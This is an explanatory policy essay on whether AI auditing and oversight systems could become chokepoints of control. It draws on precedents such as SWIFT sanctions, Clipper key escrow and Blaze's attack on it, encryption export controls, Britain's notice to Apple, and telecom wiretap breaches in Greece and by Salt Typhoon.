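# Could AI auditing infrastructure become a chokepoint that concentrates control over AI?

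## What AI oversight systems do, and how they can give someone control

AI oversight systems let people outside an AI company check what it builds and how. Governments and researchers have proposed many and begun to run some: official registers of models, tests before release, independent audits, records of how developers train their models, and tracking of the chips they train on. Whoever runs such a system gains some power over the developers who depend on it. The question is whether that power could turn the system into a chokepoint, a point that many parties must pass through and where whoever controls it can cut them off.

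Suppose a developer has finished a model, and the law forbids release without a certificate from one national office. The developer applies in March and has no answer by June. Because the office has not refused, the developer has no decision to appeal and no reasons to rebut, while a competitor that got its certificate in two weeks is signing up customers. The office may be short of staff, or a minister may have intervened, and outsiders cannot tell which. Whether the developer can release the model anyway depends on whether the system is fail-open, meaning the release goes ahead when the authority gives no answer, or fail-closed, meaning it waits. A fail-closed rule gives the office a veto (the ability of one party, acting alone, to stop a model from being trained, released or run) that it can use without ever making a decision.

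### Why anyone wants to check, and what there is to check

When a company says that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, or that thieves cannot reach its files, outsiders mostly have to take its word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less independent scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Developers sometimes let assessors in, but usually under private contracts, and the developers can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Many of the details are confidential for good reason and take an expert to interpret, so publishing everything would not solve the problem.

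As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues propose audits, in which an outside party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices. Auditors would look for misuse, unintended behaviour, weak information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would have access to model internals, training processes, the company's allocation of computing work and its governance records, and could interview staff. That is a lot of access, but any serious check would probably need nearly as much.

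Oversight systems have few things to check. A *model* is the program that results from training. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The *training run* sets the weights by passing huge amounts of data through the model and correcting them a little each time. *Compute* is the computing work this takes, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Engineers often estimate it at six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. The *chips* that do this work are specialised processors, and a large run may need thousands of them in one data centre.

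Unlike everything else on that list, chips can't be copied like a file. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons compute appeals to regulators. Large clusters are detectable, sellers can exclude a buyer, officials can measure the quantity of compute, and a few companies dominate key steps of chip production. Someone looking for a chokepoint would want nearly the same properties, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of their own proposals.

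### Keys, signatures, hashes and commitments

Much of the machinery for checking AI comes from cryptography, and four tools cover most of it.

An encryption key is a long number that software uses to scramble and unscramble data. Many systems use a pair of keys, a public key that the owner gives to everyone and a private key that the owner keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only someone with the private key can read it. Key escrow, which means leaving a copy of the private key with a third party, has been contentious because anyone who obtains that copy can read the messages too.

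The owner of a key pair can also use it to sign files. The owner combines a file with the private key to produce a short digital signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this owner signed exactly this file. A signature alone doesn't restrict how the file is used, but if a manufacturer builds a chip to run only software signed with a particular key, whoever holds that key decides what the chip can run.

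A hash is a fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. Cryptographers have published no practical way to recover an unknown file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

A developer can use a hash to make a commitment, which lets others check later whether a record has changed. Suppose the developer keeps a training log *m*, which records the data, the settings and the copies of the model saved during training. It adds a random number *r* and publishes *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function. Outsiders learn nothing useful from *c*, because the random number prevents them from guessing at the log and testing their guesses. Two years later, the developer shows *r* and *m* to an inspector, who recomputes the hash. If the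 result equals *c*, the log has not changed since the developer published *c*. This check can't show whether the log was true when the developer wrote it.

### Four powers

An oversight system can give its operator any of four powers:

- **to see**: to obtain information about a developer, a model or a chip that the public does not have;
- **to certify**: to state, with some authority, that a claim is true or that a developer meets a standard;
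- **to permit**: to decide whether training, release or use may begin;
- **to disable**: to stop something that is already running.

An overseer can see what happens in a system without having the power to approve it or to cut anyone off. Since 2001 the US Treasury has searched records of international payments for traces of terrorist finance. According to the Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers*, the programme can examine only payments that have already happened and cannot block live ones. Banks therefore do not wait for its consent before sending money. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how American agencies collected enormous quantities of data from internet and telephone companies, while the government lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off.

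A certificate doesn't stop a release by itself either. A developer whose auditor refuses to sign is embarrassed but can still release its model. The auditor's signature becomes a permit once somebody else requires it. A legislature can do so by statute, an insurer by declining to cover a company without a certificate, and a cloud provider by declining to host its models. The auditor's methods and legal status may stay the same, and it may never have wanted this power. The shift is hard to avoid entirely, because an audit that no one relies on changes little. Brundage and colleagues name insurers and investors among the people who need reliable audits, and they call for stronger incentives for companies to adopt them.

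A voluntary check can also become a release requirement in practice without a statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review of advanced models, for up to 30 days before release. Later that month OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) said the administration had approved these customers. OpenAI more mildly called them partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. Quartz (2026) judged that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary framework and amounted to a government-curated access list. The wider release came on 9 July, after the government had reportedly agreed to it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026). The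 delay was short, about two weeks from the announcement, but the voluntary review had come to function like release approval.

The power to disable AI models was used in the same month. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bar included foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for all users in all regions, LBC reported. The government therefore acted through a trade law that was not written as an AI audit scheme, and part of the shutdown took place at a cloud provider. Licences that a chip must renew to keep working would move the shutdown into the hardware.

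### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman's theory of "weaponized interdependence" describes how shared infrastructure gives one party this kind of leverage. They developed it to explain how states coerce each other through networks that businesses built for convenience.

The argument starts with how networks grow. New members tend to join where many others already are, because a service is worth more when more people use it. A few nodes therefore become hubs, with far more connections than the rest. A rival then has to persuade many users to move together, even if its product is better. A state with legal or physical control over a hub can exploit it in two ways. It can gather information from whatever passes through, which is called the *panopticon effect* after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few watchers can observe everyone. It can also limit or punish other parties'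 use of the hub, which is called the *chokepoint effect*.

Their main example is SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it as a shared network in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that a New York bank, the future Citibank, was developing. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

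SWIFT was used as a panopticon first. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier, much like a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. The subpoenas were especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a duplicate set of its records in Virginia. The programme ran in secret for years. A 2010 agreement between the United States and the European Union now restrains it. Europol, the EU's police agency, verifies requests for data stored in the EU, and independent overseers can block a search. The US Treasury says the data may be used only for counter-terrorism, which excludes even investigations into the spread of weapons.

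Cutting banks off took longer. In January 2012 a private American campaign group pressed SWIFT to drop Iran's banks. In February a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT itself, and in March the EU prohibited services to the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. On 15 March SWIFT announced that it would disconnect them two days later, and its chief executive called the step "extraordinary and unprecedented" (Swift, 2012). DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number at about 30. SWIFT has since repeated the step, suspending Iranian banks in 2018 and disconnecting Belarusian institutions in 2022 and Russian ones in 2022 and 2025.

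The 2018 episode is the most instructive for AI. On its website, Swift says that it "has no authority to make sanctions decisions" and follows EU law. But for the 2018 suspension it cites no EU regulation, only the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman treat the suspension as a response to threatened American sanctions, at a time when the EU opposed cutting Iran off. An operator can therefore be sincerely neutral and still do what a government wants, so who controls a hub depends on who can give its operator orders or threaten it.

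A state that controls a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it use that control. For banks, the United States had a Treasury office that administers sanctions. It had nothing comparable for the internet, and several administrations thought an open network served American interests anyway. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many sellers for any single point to control it. Heavy use of a chokepoint also weakens it over time, because its targets start building ways around it.

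Farrell and Newman write about states, but Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the condition as one in which "an actor" exploits its position in a network. That actor could also be an audit firm, a cloud provider or a chip maker. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon*, argues from the history of SWIFT that legal interventions at critical points made the network usable for surveillance. Law could do this much faster with AI. SWIFT took almost four decades to go from a banking convenience to a tool for cutting off a country's banks, whereas a statute that requires every developer to use one register or one testing office creates a hub on the day it takes effect.

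### What would count as a yes

An AI oversight system is a worrying chokepoint if it meets all three of these conditions: one party can use it to stop others, that party would lose little by doing so, and it can do so for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the oversight.

*One party able to stop others* means that the others have no practical way around that party. An essay in Foreign Affairs gives a rough benchmark from economic warfare, where the country controlling a true chokepoint typically holds close to 90 percent of the relevant market. By contrast, the essay notes, the United States takes only about 13 percent of the world's imports, which limits what its tariffs can force other countries to do. By this standard, one auditor among ten equals is not a chokepoint, but a body that decides which auditors may practise could be.

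The costs meant by *low cost* include anything that would make the holder hesitate, such as a court that can quickly reverse the decision, a duty to publish reasons, or customers who would leave. The test specifies *unrelated reasons* so that it excludes a safety office doing its job by blocking a dangerous model, but includes blocking a model to win a trade concession, punish a critic or protect a favoured competitor. Because the test concerns what the holder could do, a holder that has never misused its power can still meet it.

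The cut-off of Iran's banks in 2012 meets the test only in part. It served nuclear policy, which has nothing to do with the purpose of a messaging service, but Farrell and Newman doubt that either the United States or the EU would have managed it alone. The 2018 suspension comes closer, because American pressure was enough to bring it about against European wishes. But in response, European politicians began to discuss payment channels of their own.

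The American actions of June 2026 are harder to classify because the government's reasons are disputed. It held back the newest models of two leading developers within a month, which shows that it has the power to do so. The main consequence for the government seems to have been criticism. AsiaOne quoted Representative Lori Trahan, who objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Officials cited cybersecurity, which was the purpose of the review. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, replied that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable offline. If he was right, the government had either made a mistake or had some other motive, and the developer would have lost the same two weeks in both cases.

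## Key escrow: leaving decryption keys with a third party

Governments that wanted to read encrypted messages faced an early version of the problem AI overseers now have. They wanted access that only officials could use, and somebody had to hold the key. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, tamper-resistant hardware that would strongly encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every chip's key.

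Matt Blaze, then a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that AT&T announced a device in 1992 that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, hurriedly designed an alternative with key escrow, called Clipper. AT&T agreed to build Clipper into its device, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the devices at over $1,000 each. AT&T then recalled the models without escrow, although no law had forbidden them.

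### How Clipper worked

1. A facility programmed each chip with a 32-bit serial number and a secret 80-bit *unit key*. It split the unit key into two parts and sent one part to each of two federal agencies, the escrow agents.
2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit *session key*, which encrypted that call.
3. The chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key. It added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other data so that the receiver can detect errors or tampering. Then it encrypted the whole package with a *family key* that all the chips had in common. The result was the Law Enforcement Access Field.
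4. The chip sent this field along with the call. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it had received a field with a valid checksum.
5. Police with a warrant recorded the call and the field, removed the outer layer of encryption with the family key, read the serial number and sent it to both agents.
6. Each agent returned its part of the unit key. The police combined the parts, used the unit key to recover the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call.

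The field is E<sub>F</sub>(serial number, E<sub>U</sub>(*K*), checksum), where *F* is the family key, *U* the unit key, *K* the session key, and E means "encrypt" with the key in the subscript. The serial number takes 32 bits, the encrypted session key 80 and the checksum 16, for a total of 128. The unit key has two parts, *A* and *B*, such that *U* = *A* ⊕ *B*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Someone who steals only *A* learns nothing about *U*.

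The split protected against one careless or corrupt office, but it was weaker against the government as a whole because both agents answered to the same president. One was the standards institute NIST, part of the Commerce Department (NIST, 1994), and the other was a division of the Treasury. The unit key was also permanent. Once the police had it, they could decrypt any other recorded call from that chip, and the public had to trust them to delete the key when the warrant expired. Under the Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components* (1994), breaking the release rules was no ground for excluding otherwise lawful wiretap evidence, so a defendant could make little use of the rules in court.

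Outsiders could not examine the design properly either. The cipher and the method for creating the access field were classified, so NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) refers to both without specifying them. Nearly all comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, according to the Federal Register (1994). Five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted guarantees that it was not a first step towards banning other encryption. The government replied that the standard was voluntary, but NIST also pointed out in February 1994 that federal agencies could now require escrowed encryption in equipment they bought, which gave manufacturers a reason to adopt it.

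### Blaze's forged access field

The NSA gave Blaze a sample of a newer device, a plug-in computer card containing a chip related to the Clipper chip, and agreed to let him publish what he found. He asked how the chip forced people to send the access field.

A receiving chip had the session key and the family key but not the sender's unit key, so it could not check that the field contained a usable copy of the session key. It could only check the 16-bit checksum, which had 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible values. A random 128-bit string therefore had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

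So a cheating user could generate random strings and test each one on their own card until one passed. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured about 38 milliseconds per test. An average search would take 65,536 × 0.038 seconds, or about 42 minutes, and 60 cards in parallel would cut that to under 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used this search. The receiving chip accepted the forged field and worked normally, but an eavesdropper who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a useless key. If the sender and receiver were both willing to cheat, they didn't need the search, because the sender could leave out the real field and the receiver's card could generate one for itself.

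The attack mainly threatened escrow for email, fax and stored files, where a programmer could distribute a software patch that ordinary users could install without special skill. It was not much use for live telephone calls, probably the government's richest source of wiretap intelligence, because nobody would wait 42 minutes for a connection. It did not let anyone read other people's messages, and Blaze noted that it arguably made cheating users safer, since it removed the government's access to their messages.

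NIST replied that the basic design objective had "clearly" been met, because users got secure communications and the police could still use lawful wiretaps. That was a fair defence for telephones but not for computers, where the police could use those wiretaps only if their targets did not cheat. A longer checksum would have stopped the search, but the 128-bit field had no room for one, and enlarging it would have meant re-engineering much of the system. If the chip had shut down after several invalid fields, a vandal could have disabled it by injecting noise into the line.

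AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with Clipper. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even without his paper, mostly for economic reasons, though the paper may have hastened the end. By then, software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, while Clipper required special hardware. NIST didn't formally withdraw the standard until October 2015.

### Export licences as a veto

Clipper was voluntary, but the government had a much stronger tool in export controls. American law treated encryption as a munition, in the same category as rocket launchers. Companies could sell any cipher at home, but they needed a State Department licence to export it. Even putting free encryption software online required an arms control licence. Blaze calls the export controls the stick and Clipper the carrot. Products with Clipper could be freely exported, while a company that used strong encryption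 without government access could expect to be refused a licence.

This in effect gave the government a veto over products sold worldwide without a domestic ban. Software companies did not want to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, and some shipped only the weak one. The licences came from a law against selling arms to enemies, but the government could also use them to bargain over the design of office software. After the Commerce Department took over the licensing of commercial encryption at the end of 1996, its rules, including *Encryption items transferred from U.S. Munitions List to Commerce Control List*, set criteria for key escrow products and for the agents who would hold the keys.

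The veto ended in 2000, when the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) attribute this in *Keys Under Doormats* to pressure from industry, looser European export rules, court rulings against the controls and the growth of online commerce. This is a fairly encouraging precedent for anyone worried about a permanent chokepoint, although the veto lasted through the years when engineers built the foundations of the web.

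Export versions of web encryption set up connections with keys of only 512 bits, which was already weak protection in the 1990s. Many websites kept supporting these versions after the policy ended so as not to lose visitors with old software, and in 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit this.

The first, called FREAK, was disclosed in March. When a browser connects to a website, the two negotiate which cipher to use. An attacker on the same network could alter the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. Websites that still supported such keys supplied one, and browsers with a bug accepted it even though they had requested a stronger key. The attacker could then break the 512-bit key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing, and read or change the traffic.

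Logjam, which followed in May, used a similar trick against Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret over an open line. Many servers used the same few 512-bit prime numbers for it. The researchers spent about a week on calculations for one of these primes, and then needed around a minute to break each connection that used it. About 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were initially vulnerable.

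This is the best-documented harm in this history because the researchers demonstrated the attacks on current software. It is much less clear how often criminals or spies used them against real people. The controls had applied only to exports, but the weakness affected Americans too because everyone's browsers and servers had to work together.

### What the experts predicted

In 1997 a group of cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, studied what it would take to run key escrow for everybody. Many of them helped write *Keys Under Doormats* in 2015, after FBI Director James Comey and British Prime Minister David Cameron called for exceptional access, a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data.

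According to the 1997 study, meeting the demand for quick and reliable access requires an escrow agent to keep extremely sensitive keys ready for use at all times. An insider might sell them, an intruder might steal them, or a clerk might hand them over in response to a forged request. The system would involve an immense number of agencies, products and users, and every escrow scheme published at the time had major flaws. Abelson and colleagues believe the study helped persuade policymakers to drop mandatory access.

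By 2015 their case had become stronger in one respect, because companies were switching to *forward secrecy*. In older systems, a sender encrypted each session key with the recipient's long-lived public key. Anyone who recorded the traffic and later stole the matching private key could read all of it, including messages from years before. With forward secrecy, the two computers negotiate a new key for each session and delete it right after use, so a thief who breaks in later can't read earlier messages. Escrow requires copies of these keys to survive, and one stolen escrow key would expose every message it had ever covered. Abelson and colleagues conclude that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy.

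Some modern encryption uses a single key both to hide a message and to prove that it came from the right sender. An escrow agent with that key could forge messages as well as read them. This might cause problems for police work, since a defendant could argue that someone with access to the key had fabricated the evidence.

The second concern was complexity. Each new feature can interact with existing ones in ways the designers did not foresee, and an access requirement would reach hundreds of thousands of developers around the world, many of them without a security team. Access features would also be hard to test openly, because the police want to use them secretly. Blaze's discovery illustrates the problem. The NSA had designed the Clipper chip and a panel of civilian experts had reviewed its cipher, but one researcher with a sample card still found a flaw in the escrow mechanism.

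The third was the concentration of risk. Keys that open everything are worth far more to a thief than the keys to one account. Security engineers can protect such keys well by storing them on machines with no network connection, or by splitting them among several people who must all take part before anyone can use them. Both methods are slow on purpose, since someone has to travel to a vault, or several keyholders have to examine a request and agree to it. Police who want messages within minutes, at any hour, cannot wait for this, so the keys would have to sit online, less protected, where software could use them automatically. Clipper's two-agency split would have come under the same pressure if escrow had spread to millions of devices and thousands of police forces.

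Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the hardest problem. If the US government can demand access, the British and Chinese governments can too, and it is unclear who would hold the keys to a message between an American company and a Chinese one.

Nobody knows whether this prediction would have come true, because no government ever deployed mass escrow, and so there was no large database of Clipper keys to steal. The prediction rests on reasoning about how systems fail and on breaches of comparable targets. Thieves took sensitive records on federal employees from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many agencies relied, and unknown parties used the lawful wiretapping functions of a Greek telephone network to spy on ministers. These breaches make the prediction credible, but we can't infer from them how often keys would be stolen from a well-run escrow agent.

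The police also made predictions, and the early ones were poor. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40 percent of wiretaps, and perhaps none, would be intelligible. In 2010, according to Blaze, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 reported wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They got it in other ways, usually through the computers at either end. But these figures date from before the big messaging services and phone makers encrypted by default, so they are a bad guide to how much evidence investigators lose to encryption now.

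### The case for a way in

One argument for escrow is that companies already use it voluntarily. Many firms keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, because people forget passwords, leave or die. Abelson and colleagues concede this, but say that scaling up a corporate mechanism to a global one is hard. Apple already runs a kind of escrow on an enormous scale. Under the standard settings of its iCloud storage service, it holds the keys to customers' backups and photos in its own data centres so that it can help people who are locked out. This also lets it produce the data for a court. Most customers seem content with the arrangement.

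Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, built on that practice in a proposal that became widely known in 2018. His design, CLEAR, covered locked phones but not messages in transit. The manufacturer would create a key pair, put the public key in every phone and guard the private key in a vault. Each phone would encrypt its passcode with the public key and store the result. Police who had seized a phone and obtained a warrant would read the encrypted passcode off the device and send it to the manufacturer, whose staff would decrypt it and send back the passcode. Unlocking a phone this way would permanently freeze its contents, so that the police could not plant evidence and the owner could see that it had been unlocked.

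CLEAR answers several objections to Clipper. The police need the physical phone, which makes mass surveillance impractical and means that an intruder who stole the vault key still couldn't read anyone's messages remotely. Ozzie also argued that manufacturers already protect the keys they use to sign software updates, which are just as dangerous. Anyone with those keys could send malicious software to every phone.

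Matthew Green, a cryptographer who co-wrote *Keys Under Doormats*, replied that the comparison fails because the vault key would be used far more often. A company signs updates occasionally, under tight control. Police forces hold thousands of locked phones, so staff would be using the vault key constantly, and every use is a chance for theft or fraud. The manufacturer would also have to recognise genuine requests from countless police forces at home and abroad. Finally, the freeze depends on a chip that nobody can tamper with, and phone makers have struggled to build one. I think these objections identify risks but don't prove that the scheme cannot work, and Ozzie's supporters could reasonably say that the current practice of police buying hacking tools from private firms is also risky.

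Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, suggested in 2018 that a messaging service could silently add a police officer to a suspect's group chat. This would require no stored keys. The messages would stay end-to-end encrypted, but the officer's device would be able to decrypt them too. Critics called this invisible participant the "ghost user". The officials compared the method to a traditional wiretap, and the comparison has some merit. The method would target one conversation at a time and would expose only messages sent after the officer was added, leaving forward secrecy intact for earlier ones.

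In 2019 a coalition that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, along with civil liberties groups and security experts, objected to the proposal in an open letter. Users of an encrypted chat rely on the service to tell them whose keys are in the conversation. To hide the ghost, the service would have to give them a false list and suppress the usual warning about a new participant. If the software could do this for the police, a hacker or a dishonest employee could try to do it too, and users would have no way to tell. The proposal removes the key database, but it would let someone break into a conversation through the company that controls the list of participants.

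### Britain's order to Apple

The dispute is now before a British court. Apple offers an optional iCloud setting, Advanced Data Protection, that keeps the keys to most data on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data or give it to the police. In early 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to make sure it could provide access to such data anywhere in the world.

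The government had used a *technical capability notice*. *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) explains that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include the ability to remove its own encryption. The notice does not authorise surveillance by itself. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice without the minister's permission.

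Apple did not build the access. In February 2025 it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, which left them with standard protection, where Apple holds the keys. The order was meant to let the police see data, but its first visible effect was to deny a security feature to everyone in the country who had not yet turned it on. Those users have less protection than they could have had, even if no intruder has stolen their backups.

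The strongest pressure on the British government came from the United States. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The *Financial Times* reported on 1 October that a new order had followed in September, and *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes that order as limited to users in Britain. The US government had enough leverage to obtain an exemption for its own citizens, but British users had no comparable ally.

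The court dismissed Apple's first legal challenge after what it called a change of circumstances, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty are also suing. The case is before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears claims about surveillance, partly in secret. Until November the government would not confirm that there was a notice. In a letter quoted in the tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), two members of the US Congress said Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

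On 19 November 2026 the judges rejected that secrecy and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains that they inferred the government had authorised the briefings behind newspaper reports citing official sources, so confirming the notice would tell hostile actors little that was new. Keenan and Basri call this the first time a court has confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The notice's contents remain secret, and much of the evidence will stay secret too.

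The government argues that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". In its statement in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), it compared the power to a judge's power to authorise a search of a home or car, and said that elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, not technology companies. This is a serious argument about democracy, but it would be more persuasive if voters had been allowed to know about the decision. The comparison with a house search is also incomplete, because a search warrant does not require builders to change the locks on every house.

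The tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple questions whether the law lets ministers regulate a company's security features at all. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection, but existing users could keep it for now. Apple cannot switch it off remotely because it does not have their keys, but it says they will eventually have to turn it off themselves to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple has not set a deadline, and Tsai (2026), in *Two-Tier Encryption in the UK*, wonders whether it will ever enforce one.

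## Wiretapping capabilities required by law

No government has deployed mass key escrow, but several have required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. The United States has done so since 1994, and its wiretap law is probably the closest we have to a real-world test of the predictions in *Keys Under Doormats*. Police have used the built-in access in many thousands of investigations, but spies have also used it.

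### What CALEA requires

The US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because it feared that new telephone technology would leave the police unable to carry out court-approved wiretaps. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, summarises the law's requirements in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). A carrier must be able to intercept a particular customer's communications and deliver them to the government, along with call-identifying information such as the numbers dialled. It must do this unobtrusively, without exposing the surveillance or the communications of anyone the court order does not cover.

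CALEA also limits the government. Police can't dictate the design of a carrier's equipment or forbid a feature, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. Section 105 requires a court order or other lawful authority for an interception inside a carrier's switching premises. A carrier employee also has to take part in activating it, so on paper the police can't start one by themselves.

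The law originally covered telephone companies. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers with their own facilities and to internet calling services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, reasoning that both had replaced much of local telephone service.

### From court order to police line

American wiretaps are most often used in drug investigations. To listen to a dealer's mobile phone, detectives apply to a judge, who can authorise up to 30 days of listening and extend the period later. The detectives take the order to the dealer's carrier, where an employee sets up the tap.

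Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, explain what happens next in a network built with switches from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. A switch is the computer that connects one telephone to another. The employee fills in a form in a management program, which keeps a list of requested taps. Whenever the dealer makes a call, a second program, inside the switch, sends a copy of the conversation to a telephone line that the police use. The police can understand the copy because the call, though encrypted on the radio link to the dealer's phone, is unprotected while it crosses the carrier's core network.

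The switch keeps its own list of active taps, which an auditor can compare with the list of requests. A tap without a matching request is a good sign that somebody is listening illegally.

The police often want only the phone numbers. A *pen register* records the numbers a phone calls, and a *trap-and-trace* order covers the numbers that call it. Neither captures what people say, and the agency stores the results in its own systems.

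Such arrangements have failed in three ways: outsiders have taken them over, insiders have abused them, and people have started using them for something other than their original purpose.

### Vodafone Greece

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, intruders installed software in three switching centres of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. They added a fourth centre in October. They tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The intruders' software used Ericsson's tapping program to copy each call to a set of "shadow" mobile phones. Nobody knows how many calls they listened to or recorded.

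The intruders never used the management program, so no request appeared in any list. Their software kept the targets' numbers in its own hidden memory and altered the command that shows which programs are running. An operator who typed a harmless command followed by six spaces could turn off the switch's log and its alarm.

The intruders exposed themselves by accident on 24 January 2005, when they updated their software and the update stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson found the intrusion in early March, about seven months after it began. Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed at once, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace the shadow phones. The company later wiped access logs during an upgrade and destroyed the visitor books for the relevant period. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote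 their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible. They found no conclusive evidence of inside help, so this looks like a takeover by outsiders, though inside help can't be ruled out.

No Greek mandate caused the wiretapping, since the decree that set out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the software removed. Vodafone had not bought the interception option either. The tapping program had arrived in 2003 as part of a general software upgrade, and *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Vodafone would have had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars to activate the feature. Mandates in other countries may still have contributed, since they gave Ericsson a reason to build interception into its standard product.

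The intruders could perhaps have written the copying function themselves, since they wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code for an obscure type of switch. But that would have taken more work and given them more chances to make the kind of mistake that exposed them. The half-installed system may have been the worst combination, because Vodafone had the program that taps calls but not the one that keeps a record of the taps. Vodafone ordered the full version later in 2005.

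### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 the public learned that Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. They breached at least nine, including AT&T, Verizon and Lumen, over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). The FBI (2025) says the hackers stole call logs, the private communications of a limited number of people, and "select information subject to court-ordered US law enforcement requests".

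In December 2024, officials described the wiretap systems as "one of several targets", The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems* reported. (CISA is the US cybersecurity agency.) This corrected the impression from early press coverage that the hackers had come for those systems. Investigators could reconstruct the order of events at two of the companies. The hackers there were exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA equipment, an FBI official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024).

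According to the FCC, the Salt Typhoon hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and did not need secret ones. Many of the machines they entered did not keep proper logs. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. One of the weaknesses it identified was SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange instructions. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, though not to break in.

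So the general intrusion and the theft of call logs would almost certainly have happened without CALEA. The logs were the largest part of what the hackers took, and carriers keep them regardless of the law.

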